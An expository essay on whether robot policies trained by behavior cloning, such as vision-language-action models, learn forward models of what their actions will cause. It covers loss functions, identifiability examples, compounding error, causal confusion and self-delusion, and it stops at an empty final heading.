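# Whether robot policies trained by imitation learn what their own actions will do

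## What it would mean for a policy to contain a forward model

Behavior cloning teaches robots by example. A person steers a robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to output, for each recorded observation, the action the person took. The trained network is a policy, a rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Policies trained largely in this way can now put dishes in the sink and make beds in homes that were not in their training data. But behavior cloning scores only how well the network's action matches the person's. It does not score predictions of what that action will cause, or of what a different action would have caused. Whether such policies come to contain knowledge of these effects anyway is an open question in robotics, and people who disagree about it often mean different things by "contain".

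### One robot, one mug

To demonstrate picking up a mug from a kitchen counter, an operator moves the robot's arm to the mug by remote control, closes the gripper around the handle and lifts. Perhaps fifty times a second, a computer records an observation and an action. The observation consists of camera images and the angles of the robot's joints. The action is the operator's command, which gives the positions that the joints and gripper should move to next. Five seconds of recording produces 250 pairs of observation and action, all with the same text label, such as "pick up the mug". The operator then repeats the task with the mug somewhere else, or with another mug.

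In training, the network receives one of the observations together with the label and outputs a probability distribution over actions. An optimizer adjusts the weights to make the operator's actual action more probable. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the objective as choosing the weights θ that maximize the sum of log π_θ(a | h, g) over all recorded examples, where a is the demonstrated action, h is what the robot has sensed and done so far, and g is the task. The recording also contains the camera image from a fiftieth of a second later, in which the mug has moved a little, but the network receives that image as input for the next example and never has to predict it.

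A policy is reactive if it maps the current observation, or a short window of recent ones, to actions without searching over predicted outcomes. A chess program that works through possible replies before it moves is not reactive. The simplest reactive policy is a lookup policy, which finds the training observation most similar to the current one and replays the action stored with it. With enough recordings of different mugs, a lookup policy could pick up a mug quite well, but few people would say it knows how a gripper affects a mug.

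Current policies are much larger than that, but many keep the same recipe. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a network pretrained on images and text and learns to output robot actions from camera images and an instruction. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Its observation consists of images from several cameras and the robot's configuration (joint angles, gripper pose, torso height and the speed of the wheeled base). Given an instruction such as "put away the dishes", the model first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate". It then outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced in one pass. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before it uses a new observation. A chunk in π0.5 has 50 steps, with 18 or 19 numbers per step, and the robot runs at 50 steps a second, so one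 chunk covers a second of movement. The chunk comes from a flow-matching action head, a module that turns random noise into actions by following a learned velocity field in action space. Simple controllers then drive the motors towards these targets, with no further trajectory planning or collision detection.

Although π0.5 writes out a subtask, it still counts as reactive because it does not compare the predicted outcomes of several subtasks before choosing one. Within a one-second chunk, the gripper may close on the mug and lift it, and the last twenty commands only make sense if the first thirty had their usual effect. The network may represent that effect, or it may only have learned sequences of commands that went well for the operators. With an ordinary mug, the robot would move the same way in either case.

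### What a forward model adds

A forward model maps a state and any candidate action to the state, or the sensation, that would follow. It is usually written P(s' | s, a), the probability of a next state s' given the present state s and an action a. The model must cover every candidate action, including shoves and fumbles as well as grasps.

| Term | Takes in | Gives out | With the mug |
|---|---|---|---|
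| Policy | a state | an action | reach for the handle |
| Forward model | a state and any candidate action | the next state | a push from the left would slide the mug to the right |
| Inverse model | a state and a desired next state | the action that connects them | to get the mug further right, push from the left |
| On-policy prediction | a state | what follows the action the policy will in fact take | the mug will shortly be off the counter |

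All four come out of a single joint distribution, as Zhu explains. Take the probability that the robot performs a and that s' follows. One can split it in two ways (leaving out the task and the history for brevity):

π(a | s) · P(s' | s, a) = P(s' | s) · P(a | s, s')

The left side is the policy times the forward model, and the right side is the on-policy prediction times the inverse model. Behavior cloning fits only the policy.

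A world model is any predictive model of how an environment changes, and a forward model is the part that predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, complains that researchers use "world model" inconsistently, sometimes for an explicit dynamics function that can be run step by step and sometimes for predictive structure in a network's learned representations. Cloned policies have no built-in dynamics function, so the question is whether their learned representations contain such predictive structure.

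On-policy prediction can pass for a forward model because it too concerns the future and can be very accurate. Suppose a cloned policy, faced with the mug, grasps and lifts it 98 times in 100 and fumbles twice. A readout that forecasts "the mug will be in the air" every single time will be right 98 times in 100, without representing the grasp at all. Someone who had only watched films of the robot at work could make the same forecast. Now consider a push towards the edge of the counter. The policy never does this, so the accuracy of forecasts about its own behavior has no bearing on whether it represents the fall. The algebra makes the same point. On-policy prediction is an average over the actions the policy might take,

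P(s' | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s' | s, a),

and an action with probability zero drops out of the sum. One could write down any consequence whatever for the push, even a mug that floats to the ceiling, and the average would not change.

Oh reproduces the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of questions, which places seeing (which things occur together) below doing (what would happen under a given intervention). On-policy prediction, which covers only actions the policy itself chooses, requires only seeing. A test for a forward model therefore has to include actions the policy would not have chosen.

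### Why people expect to find one, or not to

On one view, competence requires knowledge of consequences. Grasping a mug is the right action because of what grasping does. A robot that copes with unfamiliar mugs, unfamiliar counters and small mishaps cannot have a stored answer for each case, so something in it must track what its movements cause. Oh makes a strong version of this claim, that intelligence depends on prediction from an internalized model of the world and purely reactive behavior is not enough. Zhu more cautiously holds that policy learning need not involve an explicit world model, but that effective action may require a policy to capture parts of the dynamics implicitly. Recent theorems formalize this idea for agents that perform near-optimally across a wide enough range of conditions or goals.

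The opposing view is that imitation yields a mapping from observations to actions, with no model of what the actions will do. The operator chose a grasp because they knew what it would do, but the recording doesn't include that reason, and the network is trained only on what was recorded. On this view, a policy is widely competent because the demonstrations covered a wide range of situations and the network interpolates well between them.

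Skepticism about internal models has a long history in robotics. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) reviews early mobile robots such as Shakey, which built a two- or three-dimensional model of their surroundings, planned inside the model and then moved. They were extremely slow, even in rooms their builders had simplified, and one of them, the Stanford CART, lost track of its position because shadows moved with the sun. Brooks and others had meanwhile used simple logic circuits, with a little timing circuitry, to build robots whose sensors drove their behavior much more directly. They concluded that complete internal models of the environment are impossible to obtain and that competent action does not need them. The familiar slogan for this position is that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can look again has less need to store a forecast of what it will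 see.

Brooks's 1991 argument was against complete models, so it counts less clearly against forward models in cloned policies than the slogan suggests. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares its title with Brooks's earlier paper, quotes a later remark that critics often took that paper to advocate no representation at all. One can accept the argument and still expect a policy to contain a partial forward model, such as a rough expectation of how a mug responds to a push.

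Another observation in the same memo is a bigger problem for the first view. Brooks reports work by Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling in which designers can start with a full account of an agent's beliefs and goals and compile it into a circuit. An observer may legitimately describe the circuit as having beliefs, although it manipulates no symbolic statement of them when it runs. A cloned policy may be related to its demonstrator in roughly the way that circuit is related to its designer. The demonstrator's knowledge of consequences shaped the behavior, but the policy that now produces the behavior need not contain that knowledge.

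### Recoverable, decodable, used

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three claims that need different evidence.

A forward model is *recoverable from behavior* if an outsider can compute the dynamics by querying the policy and observing only its actions. The evidence is a procedure that successfully extracts those dynamics. Suppose a robot pushes a mug from the right when told to move it further left, and grasps it when told to take it off the counter. From enough such responses, an outsider can write down what pushing and grasping do, then check the result against real mugs.

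A forward model is *decodable from activations* if a separately trained readout, called a probe, can predict the consequences of actions from the policy network's internal state. Researchers usually keep the probe small. It has to succeed on cases outside its training set, including actions the policy would not take. It also has to do better than an identical probe given only the raw camera images and joint angles, since otherwise the probe may have learned the physics itself.

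An internal prediction is *used in control* if changing it changes the chosen action in the way the new prediction implies. Only an intervention can show this. For example, if a pattern of activation encodes that a mug is about to slip, strengthening that pattern should make the gripper close harder. An unrelated change in behavior would prove little, because damaging a network also changes what it does.

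Being able to recover a forward model from a policy does not guarantee that a probe can decode one inside it, because whoever recovers the model may have constructed it themselves. A table that lists the right action for every pair of state and goal would easily pass the extraction test. But each lookup only retrieves an action and doesn't compute its consequences, so there may be no prediction for a probe to find when the policy acts.

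Being able to decode information from a policy's internal state does not guarantee that the policy uses it. Two studies of robot policies illustrate this, though both concern language rather than physics. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that when the instruction changed, information about the newly named target remained recoverable from the policies' internal states but often failed to redirect them to that target. In *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026), which tested a VLA called G0.5 offline, without a robot, edits to the model's internal state made its written plan name the other arm, while its output actions still moved the original one. A probe could likewise decode the consequences of a policy's actions even if the policy does not use that information when it acts.

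The reverse implications do not always hold either. A policy that only picks up mugs might use an internal prediction of slippage at every step, but someone who saw only its grasps could not work out what a push does.

Consciousness researchers also look for forward models, and for whether a system uses them. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, derived a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. Their embodiment indicator requires a system to model "output-input contingencies", meaning how its outputs affect what it senses next, including some systematic effects, and to use that model in perception or control. They mention "forward model" as another name for this. The reasoning is that a creature that moves must distinguish the changes it causes from those that would have happened anyway, and that doing so gives it a point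 of view. Using such a model only for planning is not enough. The Go program AlphaGo searched over predicted consequences but had no body in the relevant sense. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that a later journal version recommends using such indicators to update one's credence that a system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls for similar evidence, including surprise when the usual link between action and sensation breaks. Butlin and colleagues also applied their indicator to an imitation-trained policy, the unit that moved the robot in a system called PaLM-E. They thought it might notice, from its short history of observations, that a block it should push east was moving north, and correct the movement. They doubted that this amounted to a forward model, because the unit learns which outputs go with which inputs, not how its outputs affect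 its inputs. They left the question open, and warned that settling such cases can require examining what the network encodes, as well as its architecture, training and behavior.

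## What imitation training does and does not determine

Most current cloned policies are trained with one of two loss functions. Neither includes the next observation, though a network might still learn what its actions do as a by-product of training.

### The two losses

The older loss is plain regression. The network outputs one action, and training shrinks the squared distance between that action and the demonstrator's. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, write it as

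E ‖π_θ(o) − a‖²,

where o is an observation, a is the action recorded with it, and E is the average over the training set. Zhu's log-probability objective reduces to this when the policy's output is a bell curve of fixed width centered on π_θ(o).

The loss formula does not include the next observation. If we split the mug recording into its separate observation-action pairs and mix them with the pairs from every other recording, we can no longer tell which observation followed which action. The average loss of each policy stays exactly the same, so the policy with the lowest loss does too. Therefore, if two worlds produce the same pairs equally often, every policy has the same loss in both, however much the worlds differ in what other actions would do. A network may still come to represent physics if that helps it match actions on unfamiliar observations, but the loss does not require it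 to.

Many newer policies, π0.5 among them, use flow matching instead. Training takes a recorded action a, draws random noise z with the same number of dimensions, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

I_t = t·a + (1 − t)·z.

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the demonstrator's action. In between it moves along a straight line with constant velocity a − z. The network b sees the blend, t and the observation, and learns to output that velocity by minimizing

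E ‖b_t(I_t | o) − (a − z)‖².

Suppose the action is a single number, 0.5, and the noise is −1.5. At t = 0.25 the blend is −1, and the target is 2. To choose an action, the robot's computer draws fresh noise a_0 = z and follows the learned velocity, da_t/dt = b_t(a_t | o), until t = 1. The endpoint a_1 is the action. A handful of steps is enough: Pan and colleagues use nine in most of their experiments, and π0.5 uses ten. (Black and colleagues write the target with the opposite sign, as noise minus action, which merely reverses the arrow.)

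The variable t is generation time. The computer takes t from 0 to 1 with the observation held fixed, before the robot executes any of the result. In π0.5, the velocity field moves a point through a space of at least 900 dimensions, in which every point is a possible chunk. The field gives the direction in which to revise a draft command. It does not describe how the gripper or the mug will move, so it is not a forward model, although the terms "velocity" and "time" can make it look like one.

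The full training loss of π0.5 has one more term, which scores the model's text output. Its targets include subtask labels, object locations, image captions and discretized actions, but no future camera images.

### Two worlds, one policy

A cart on a track is enough to show what the missing observation costs. Let x be the cart's distance from a mark, and let its position one step later be

x' = ax + bu.

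Here u is the action, the constant a is the share of the distance that remains if nobody pushes, and the constant b is how far one unit of action moves the cart. A demonstrator who wants the cart on the mark in one step sets x' to zero and gets u = −(a/b)x.

In World 1 the track is level, so a = 1, and one unit of action moves the cart by 2 (b = 2). In World 2 the track dips towards the mark, so the cart rolls halfway back by itself and a = 0.5. The motor is also weaker, so b = 1. The demonstrator follows the rule u = −0.5x in both worlds.

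| Action at x = 1 | World 1: x' = x + 2u | World 2: x' = 0.5x + u |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.5 (the demonstrator's) | 0 | 0 |
| u = 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| u = 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

A clone trained in World 1 would perform perfectly if moved to World 2. Its training provides no information about the bottom two rows.

Adding the next state to the loss would not help, because every recording reads "x, then −0.5x, then 0" in both worlds. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, give the general form of this ambiguity. Take any linear system with matrices A and B under the policy u = Kx. For any matrix Δ of the right shape, the system with A − ΔK in place of A and B + Δ in place of B behaves identically as long as that policy is in charge, since

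(A − ΔK) + (B + Δ)K = A + BK.

The cart is the case K = −0.5, Δ = −1. Simchowitz and Foster studied learners that must control an unknown system while learning about it. They use the ambiguity to prove that such a learner must deviate from its preferred policy to discover which system it has. A demonstrator who never deviates provides no evidence to distinguish the possible systems.

Human demonstrators do deviate. If the operator's hand wobbles and the command is −0.5x + e, the cart ends up at b·e instead of 0. A wobble of 0.1 leaves it 0.2 from the mark in World 1 and 0.1 in World 2. b can now be inferred from the recorded states, but the cloning loss still does not use that information.

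The picture changes once the demonstrator has to bring the cart to any target g. The rule becomes

u = (g − ax)/b,

and an outsider needs to put only two questions to the clone. With the cart at 0 and the target at 1, it answers 1/b, which is 0.5 in World 1 and 1 in World 2. That gives b. With the cart at 1 and the target at 0, it answers −a/b, which is −0.5 in both worlds, and since b is now known, that gives a. The outsider can then work out that u = 1 at x = 1 leads to 3 or to 1.5. This is recovery from behavior in the sense defined earlier.

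The clone's two answers determine the dynamics only because the outsider assumed that the dynamics are linear and that the clone hits its targets. Suppose the motor in World 1 saturates, so that any command stronger than 0.5 has the same effect as 0.5. The clone's answers to both questions stay the same, but u = 1 at x = 1 now leads to 2. Without the assumption of linearity, each answer shows only the effect of one action in one state, and the effects of actions that no target requires remain unknown.

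Useful variation can come from a changing target or from changes in how strongly an expert responds to errors. Yu and Ni (2026) analyze the second source in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*. Their experts minimize a cost before a deadline, and the strength of their response, K(t), can change as the deadline approaches. An observer who watches states and actions can measure K(t) and the combined behavior A − BK(t). If K(t) never changes, A and B cannot be separated, as with the cart. Yu and Ni prove that if K(t) changes richly enough, A and B can be recovered exactly from noiseless recordings. With noisy recordings, their error bounds worsen rapidly as the variation in K(t) shrinks. They too assume the linear form, and their method relies on recorded changes of state, which a cloning loss leaves out.

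### How dynamics might get in anyway

The cart example leaves out several features of real training that could give a policy knowledge of consequences. One is the demonstrator's understanding. The clone's coefficient of −0.5 is −a/b, a fact about the dynamics that the demonstrator had to know or discover. But the task depends only on this ratio, which does not determine what u = 1 would do. A wider range of tasks exposes more such combinations of a and b, as the changing target did. Even so, a table of stored responses to every situation and task would achieve an equally low loss.

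Corrective demonstrations widen the range of states in the training data. In DAgger, the expert labels states that the clone itself reaches. In DART, noise disturbs the expert during recording, so the data include recoveries. Suppose a clone in World 1 wrongly outputs 1 at x = 1 and the cart lands at 3. The expert labels that state −1.5. In World 2, the cart would land at 1.5 and the label would be −0.75. The physics affects which states appear in the data, but every label still obeys u = −0.5x. A clone that sees only the current state can therefore learn from on-policy regularities alone how to get back from 3, without learning what put it there.

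Pretraining is different because it could supply knowledge that isn't in the demonstrations. The web images and text used to pretrain π0.5's backbone, its main network, surely include a good deal about cups falling when someone pushes them off tables. A policy could learn from this about actions no operator took. But the cloning loss doesn't directly reward keeping that knowledge or connecting it to motor commands, and the module that produces π0.5's continuous actions starts from random weights. When Black and colleagues removed web data from the later robot training, performance on household chores did not change significantly, but the robot became worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects. This is consistent with web data helping the robot recognize objects. It is weak evidence about whether the policy learned what actions will do, because the backbone had already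 been trained on web data before robot training began and none of the tests measured whether the policy could predict the result of an action it didn't take.

The best argument that cloning forces some dynamics into a policy comes from action chunks, since the later commands in a chunk have to suit wherever the earlier ones will have taken the robot. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which presents a method of generating action chunks by gradually removing noise, makes the argument with a linear system, s_{k+1} = As_k + Bu_k plus random disturbances, and a demonstrator who follows u = −Ks. After j steps the expected state is (A − BK)^j s, so the best guess at the action j steps ahead is

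−K(A − BK)^j s.

The paper concludes that the learner "must implicitly learn a (task-relevant) dynamics model".

The formula supports less than that phrase suggests, because A and B enter it only through A − BK, the behavior of the system under the demonstrator's control. *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (2025) restates the result as learning the dynamics A − BK. For example, a gentler demonstrator in World 1 might follow the rule u = −0.25x. Each step then halves the distance, and the chunk from x = 1 begins −0.25, −0.125, −0.0625. A world with a = 0.75 and b = 1 produces the same halving and the same chunk, but u = 1 at x = 1 leads to 3 in World 1 and to 1.75 in the other. Producing the chunk therefore requires at most on-policy prediction. It may not require even that as an internal step, since the network can learn 0.25, 0.125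 and 0.0625 as three separate response strengths without computing where the cart will be.

Chunks from a wobbly demonstrator carry more information about b. Under the original rule, u = −0.5x, a wobble of e in the first command shifts the cart by be, so the next command includes a correction of −0.5be. A wobble of 0.1 is followed by a correction of −0.1 in World 1 and −0.05 in World 2. A generative policy that reproduces whole chunks faithfully has to match this relation between the first and second commands, which depends on b. Human inconsistency, combined with chunking, could therefore teach a cloned policy part of a forward model, at least for actions within the range of the wobbles. A regression policy would not learn this relation, because it learns the average chunk, in which the wobbles cancel. Whether flow policies learn it in practice is doubtful, given that Pan and colleagues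 found that matching the full distribution of actions contributed least to these policies' success.

### Whether compounding error calls for a model

A policy trained by behavior cloning never matches its demonstrator exactly. A small error takes the robot to a state that the demonstrations cover less well, where the next error is likely to be larger. This well-known weakness makes it look as if the policy has not learned what its actions do.

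In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell bounded how many steps a clone's mistakes can spoil. Suppose the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step of the demonstrated route, and that everything after the first mistake may go wrong. Over T steps it has T chances to make that mistake, which can spoil at most T steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about εT². With an error rate of one in a thousand, a clone could spoil up to about ten steps out of a hundred on average.

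The bound is informative only if the clone usually picks exactly the right action, which is plausible for chess moves but not for joint angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) note that a learner can get ever closer to a continuous command and still have no chance of matching it exactly. The error then depends on whether the clone and the robot together shrink or enlarge small deviations. They prove that the enlargement can be exponential, even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the system settles down if left alone. For their hardest systems, any smooth clone whose randomness does not depend on the state has an error that grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H over H steps, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130.

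The core of the proof is a two-dimensional example similar to the two carts. It uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator, that look identical along the axis where the relevant demonstrations lie. The demonstrators respond differently off that axis, but no recording shows this. A clone that imitates well on the axis must still have some response c to a sideways deviation. For one setting of the construction, the deviation is multiplied at every step by 1.4 + c in one system and by −0.9 + c in the other. No choice of c keeps both factors smaller than 1 in size. The best compromise, c = −0.25, gives 1.15 and −1.15, so a sideways error grows about sixteenfold in 20 steps in either system. Taking no action at all would have been safe in both systems, but it would not have imitated the demonstrators.

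This problem depends on the learner not knowing the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew the true system could avoid it by restricting itself to policies that stabilize the system. The learner would use that knowledge during training, to choose c. The cloned policy itself would not need a forward model and could be a fixed response such as c = −1.4.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual route and the demonstrator reliably steadies the system. In the two-system example, a few recordings of sideways deviations would show the right response directly.

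*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a method for collecting data. In some demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's command before the robot executes it, but they record the command the expert intended. The clone therefore trains on states slightly off the route, each paired with the right response. For smooth systems, they prove that when the clone trains on a mixture of clean and noisy demonstrations, its execution error is at most its training error multiplied by a factor that grows only linearly with the length of the task. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the method did about as well as DAgger and DART, although Zhang and colleagues collected all the data before training and never observed the clone's mistakes.

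Zhang and colleagues also show that imitation does not require data that vary in every direction of the state space, as identifying a system's unknown dynamics normally does. Noise in the commands mostly disturbs the robot in the directions where errors would grow fastest, and the clone can safely learn less about the other directions. For the cart, added noise would give a clone more examples of u = −0.5x at different distances, but no more information about a and b.

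Chunking, in which a robot executes several actions before looking again, can help without any change to the data. If the system settles down by itself, small errors have time to die away during a chunk, whereas a clone that reacted at every step might amplify them. Zhang and colleagues describe a chunk as the output of a policy run inside a simulator, where the first action responds to the real state, the second to the simulated next state, and so on. They prove that if the policy is stable in the simulator and the real system is stable on its own, sufficiently long chunks keep the real robot stable, even if the simulator does not resemble the real system. Matching the demonstrator's chunks constrains the simulator, but only along the demonstrator's route.

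Zhang and colleagues also separated predicting chunks from executing them. On a simulated tool-hanging task, they trained policies to predict chunks of various lengths, then varied how many of the predicted actions the robot carried out before taking a new observation. Executing somewhat longer chunks greatly raised success, while the length of the prediction mattered much less. If chunks helped mainly by making the network learn dynamics, most of the benefit should have remained when the robot discarded the later actions. Zhang and colleagues do not rule out that better internal representations also contribute. On HalfCheetah, which is not stable by itself, simple chunking failed badly. Chunking is less risky on robot arms when the policy outputs target positions, because low-level controllers of the kind π0.5 uses pull the arm towards each target and damp small deviations.

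Knowledge of dynamics may still be useful to a clone. Simchowitz and colleagues give a one-dimensional example, x' = ±1.2x + u (1.2 is an illustrative value), with the sign unknown to the policy. One successful policy alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x. One of the two must cancel the drift, so the state reaches zero within two steps without the policy ever identifying the sign. Another policy remembers its first command, subtracts it from the state that followed, divides by the starting state to get the sign, and cancels the drift from then on. This policy learns something about the dynamics, but only because it separates the effect of its own command from the rest of the change.

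## Whether a cloned policy treats its own actions as causes

### Seeing an action and performing it

A policy can separate the effect of its own command from other changes only if it distinguishes seeing an action in data from performing it. Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100. A woman who reads the forecast every morning takes her umbrella on 27 of the wet days and 7 of the dry ones. A neighbor who watches her leave will see rain on 27 of her 34 umbrella days, or 79%. If she decided by coin toss instead, it would rain on only 30% of the days she took the umbrella.

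Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two probabilities. P(rain | umbrella) = 0.79 is the probability of rain on days when we see the umbrella. P(rain | do(umbrella)) = 0.30 is the probability when someone sets the action from outside, regardless of what would normally prompt it. They differ because of a confounder, the morning's weather pattern, which affects both the umbrella (through the forecast) and the rain.

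A forward model has to give the probability of an outcome when the robot chooses the action, which can differ from the probability when the action is only observed. The two are the same if s is the full state, because s then includes whatever influenced the choice of action, so the model can be written as P(s' | s, a). But a robot has only cameras and joint sensors. Suppose the operator knows which mugs are full and lifts those slowly, but the cameras can't see inside them. Slow lifts and heavy mugs would then go together in the recordings, and a network trained on them to predict outcomes would predict a heavier load after a slow lift, although lifting slowly adds no weight. Adding prediction of the next observation to the cloning loss could therefore teach a policy something false about its actions, and more recordings of the same kind would not correct it.

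### Brake lights and traffic lights

A policy trained only by cloning predicts actions rather than outcomes, so its confusion about cause and effect shows up in what prompts it to act. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light and the brake nearly always agree, so "brake when the light is on" gives a low training error. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a network following this rule doesn't start braking. A second network, trained with the dashboard masked, has to rely on seeing pedestrians in front of the car, and it drives well.

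De Haan and colleagues tested the idea behind the brake light thought experiment in simulation, using MountainCar (a car that must rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and three Atari games. Some policies received the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a digit printed on the screen. Others had the same architecture and demonstrations but not that input. Both kinds predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error, but the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

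De Haan and colleagues also report another group's results on driving in the video game GTA V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove a little over half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

Causal confusion is a mistake about what causes the expert's actions. The network with the masked dashboard identifies those causes correctly without representing that braking turns on the light, so avoiding causal confusion is no evidence that a policy has a forward model. Causal confusion is some evidence that a policy isn't using one, because even if the first network represents that braking turns on the light, it doesn't use that fact to decide when to brake.

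Demonstrations alone were not enough to identify the right inputs, because a policy that used the wrong ones fitted the data just as well. To solve this, De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, then compared subsets by letting the network act or by asking the expert about selected states. In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes were enough to find the correct subset.

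*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the most common case, in which the misleading input is the previous action. Suppose a driver waits ten seconds at a red light and then drives for ten seconds, recorded at 50 frames a second. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong on only one frame in a thousand, the one where the light turns green. But when the policy controls the car, it repeats its own last action, so a stopped car never sets off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it when consecutive expert actions are similar and the policy can infer the last one from its input, for example by comparing two camera frames.

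One study measured how much cloned policies copy their past actions. It cloned experts on six simulated movement tasks, giving each clone two successive observations, then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The clones were more predictable than the experts on all six tasks. On Hopper, squared prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn less reward, and some clones of the running robot HalfCheetah never started to move.

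### What newer robot policies do with their history

Many current policies avoid copying because they receive no past observations to copy from. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BPP* that the best-performing robot policies typically use only the current observation, and that adding past observations has often made policies worse. Recent results are mixed for policies that do receive a history.

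Some cloned policies depend too little on their past actions, rather than too much. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, used three simulated manipulation tasks to repeat the test of how predictable a policy's actions are from its past ones. Policies trained by regression were still more predictable than the demonstrators, but diffusion policies were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the demonstrators. Training the diffusion policies to output their past actions as well as future ones brought this dependence close to the demonstrators' level and raised their success rates.

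Other policies do use their history, but represent it less accurately when their own actions produced it. In one of Sobol Mark and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit password on buttons that change places between episodes, so it has to keep track of how many it has pressed. A classifier read that number from the policy's features quite accurately on expert recordings. On the robot's own attempts, the classifier's error was 7.2 times as high if the policy had learned to predict chunks of 10 actions, and 2.9 times as high with chunks of 50. Sobol Mark and colleagues then added a loss that directly trained the network to represent the number of presses. Accuracy rose on unseen expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts it fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. They attribute this to the training data, which contain few histories with mistakes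 and corrections.

The most encouraging result is from *MEM*, in which Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) gave π0.6, a successor to π0.5, up to 54 seconds of visual memory. They used no special loss to prevent copying, yet the robot did as well as the version without memory on tasks that did not need memory. They credit varied pretraining data, which included demonstrations of uneven quality and speed as well as internet video. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) also provides evidence that a VLA can use its history selectively. Masking one completed pick-and-place event lowered the policy's count of such events by exactly one.

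In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe causal confusion as a persistent risk, because each known case has needed its own fix or costly expert queries. They note that one earlier paper rejects this diagnosis and blames the feedback between a policy's errors and its later inputs. They train a small module to correct a frozen policy. The module's training target is the operator's action minus the frozen policy's action. If the module also receives the frozen policy's action as input, it can reproduce that part of the target exactly by copying the input with its sign flipped. It must then learn the operator's whole action from a handful of corrections. Guo and colleagues prove that this version is equivalent to plain behavior cloning, and they removed the input. Their full method raised π0.5's success rate at inserting a connector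 from 10% to 53% with two hours of human data.

### A model's own actions as evidence

A cloned driving policy can wrongly treat its own past braking as evidence of a red light. A human driver's braking is good evidence because the driver could see the light, but the clone may have braked only because it was copying its own earlier braking. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a general account of this error in sequence models, which predict each item in a record from all the items before it.

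Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, placed at random. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. In the record a prize follows every choice, so P(prize | a) = 1 for either box. A model trained on this record has no information about the boxes, so it picks one at random, and P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2. But it still predicts a prize with certainty. They call this self-delusion. Better training does not fix it, because the model already predicts the expert's record perfectly.

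In a longer interaction the error builds up. Their second example has five levers. The best one pays off with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1/5 for each lever being the best, happens to pull lever 3 and wins nothing. Compare the hypothesis that lever 3 is best with the hypothesis that some other given lever is:

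| Evidence | How it changes the odds in favor of lever 3 |
|---|---|
| An expert would pull lever 3 with probability 0.6 if it were best, 0.1 if not | × 6 |
| Lever 3 fails to pay with probability 0.25 if it is best, 0.75 if not | × 1/3 |
| Both together | × 2 |

The losing pull raises the probability that lever 3 is best from 1/5 to 1/3, and every further losing pull doubles the odds again. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulated runs, lever 1 was best, but the model chose lever 3 on 19 of 20 pulls and won five times.

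Their remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions, which means dropping the first row of the table and keeping the second. This lowers the probability for lever 3 from 1/5 to 1/13. In three simulated runs with this rule, the model chose the best lever in 14 of the last 15 pulls.

A trained network has no row to delete, so Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching", in which an expert who knows the hidden fact is available throughout training. The network acts, its action enters the history, and the loss compares its prediction with what the expert would have done at that point. The procedure resembles DAgger, but DAgger matters less as the clone gets closer to the expert, while counterfactual teaching addresses hidden information, which misleads even a perfect imitator. Ortega and colleagues leave open the case of behavior cloning from fixed recordings, where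 there is no expert to ask.

They also state that the problem disappears if the observations reveal the hidden fact. The action then carries no further information about that fact, so conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same answer. For example, a camera that shows the inside of the mug removes the difficulty with slow lifts.

### Agents that learned to experiment

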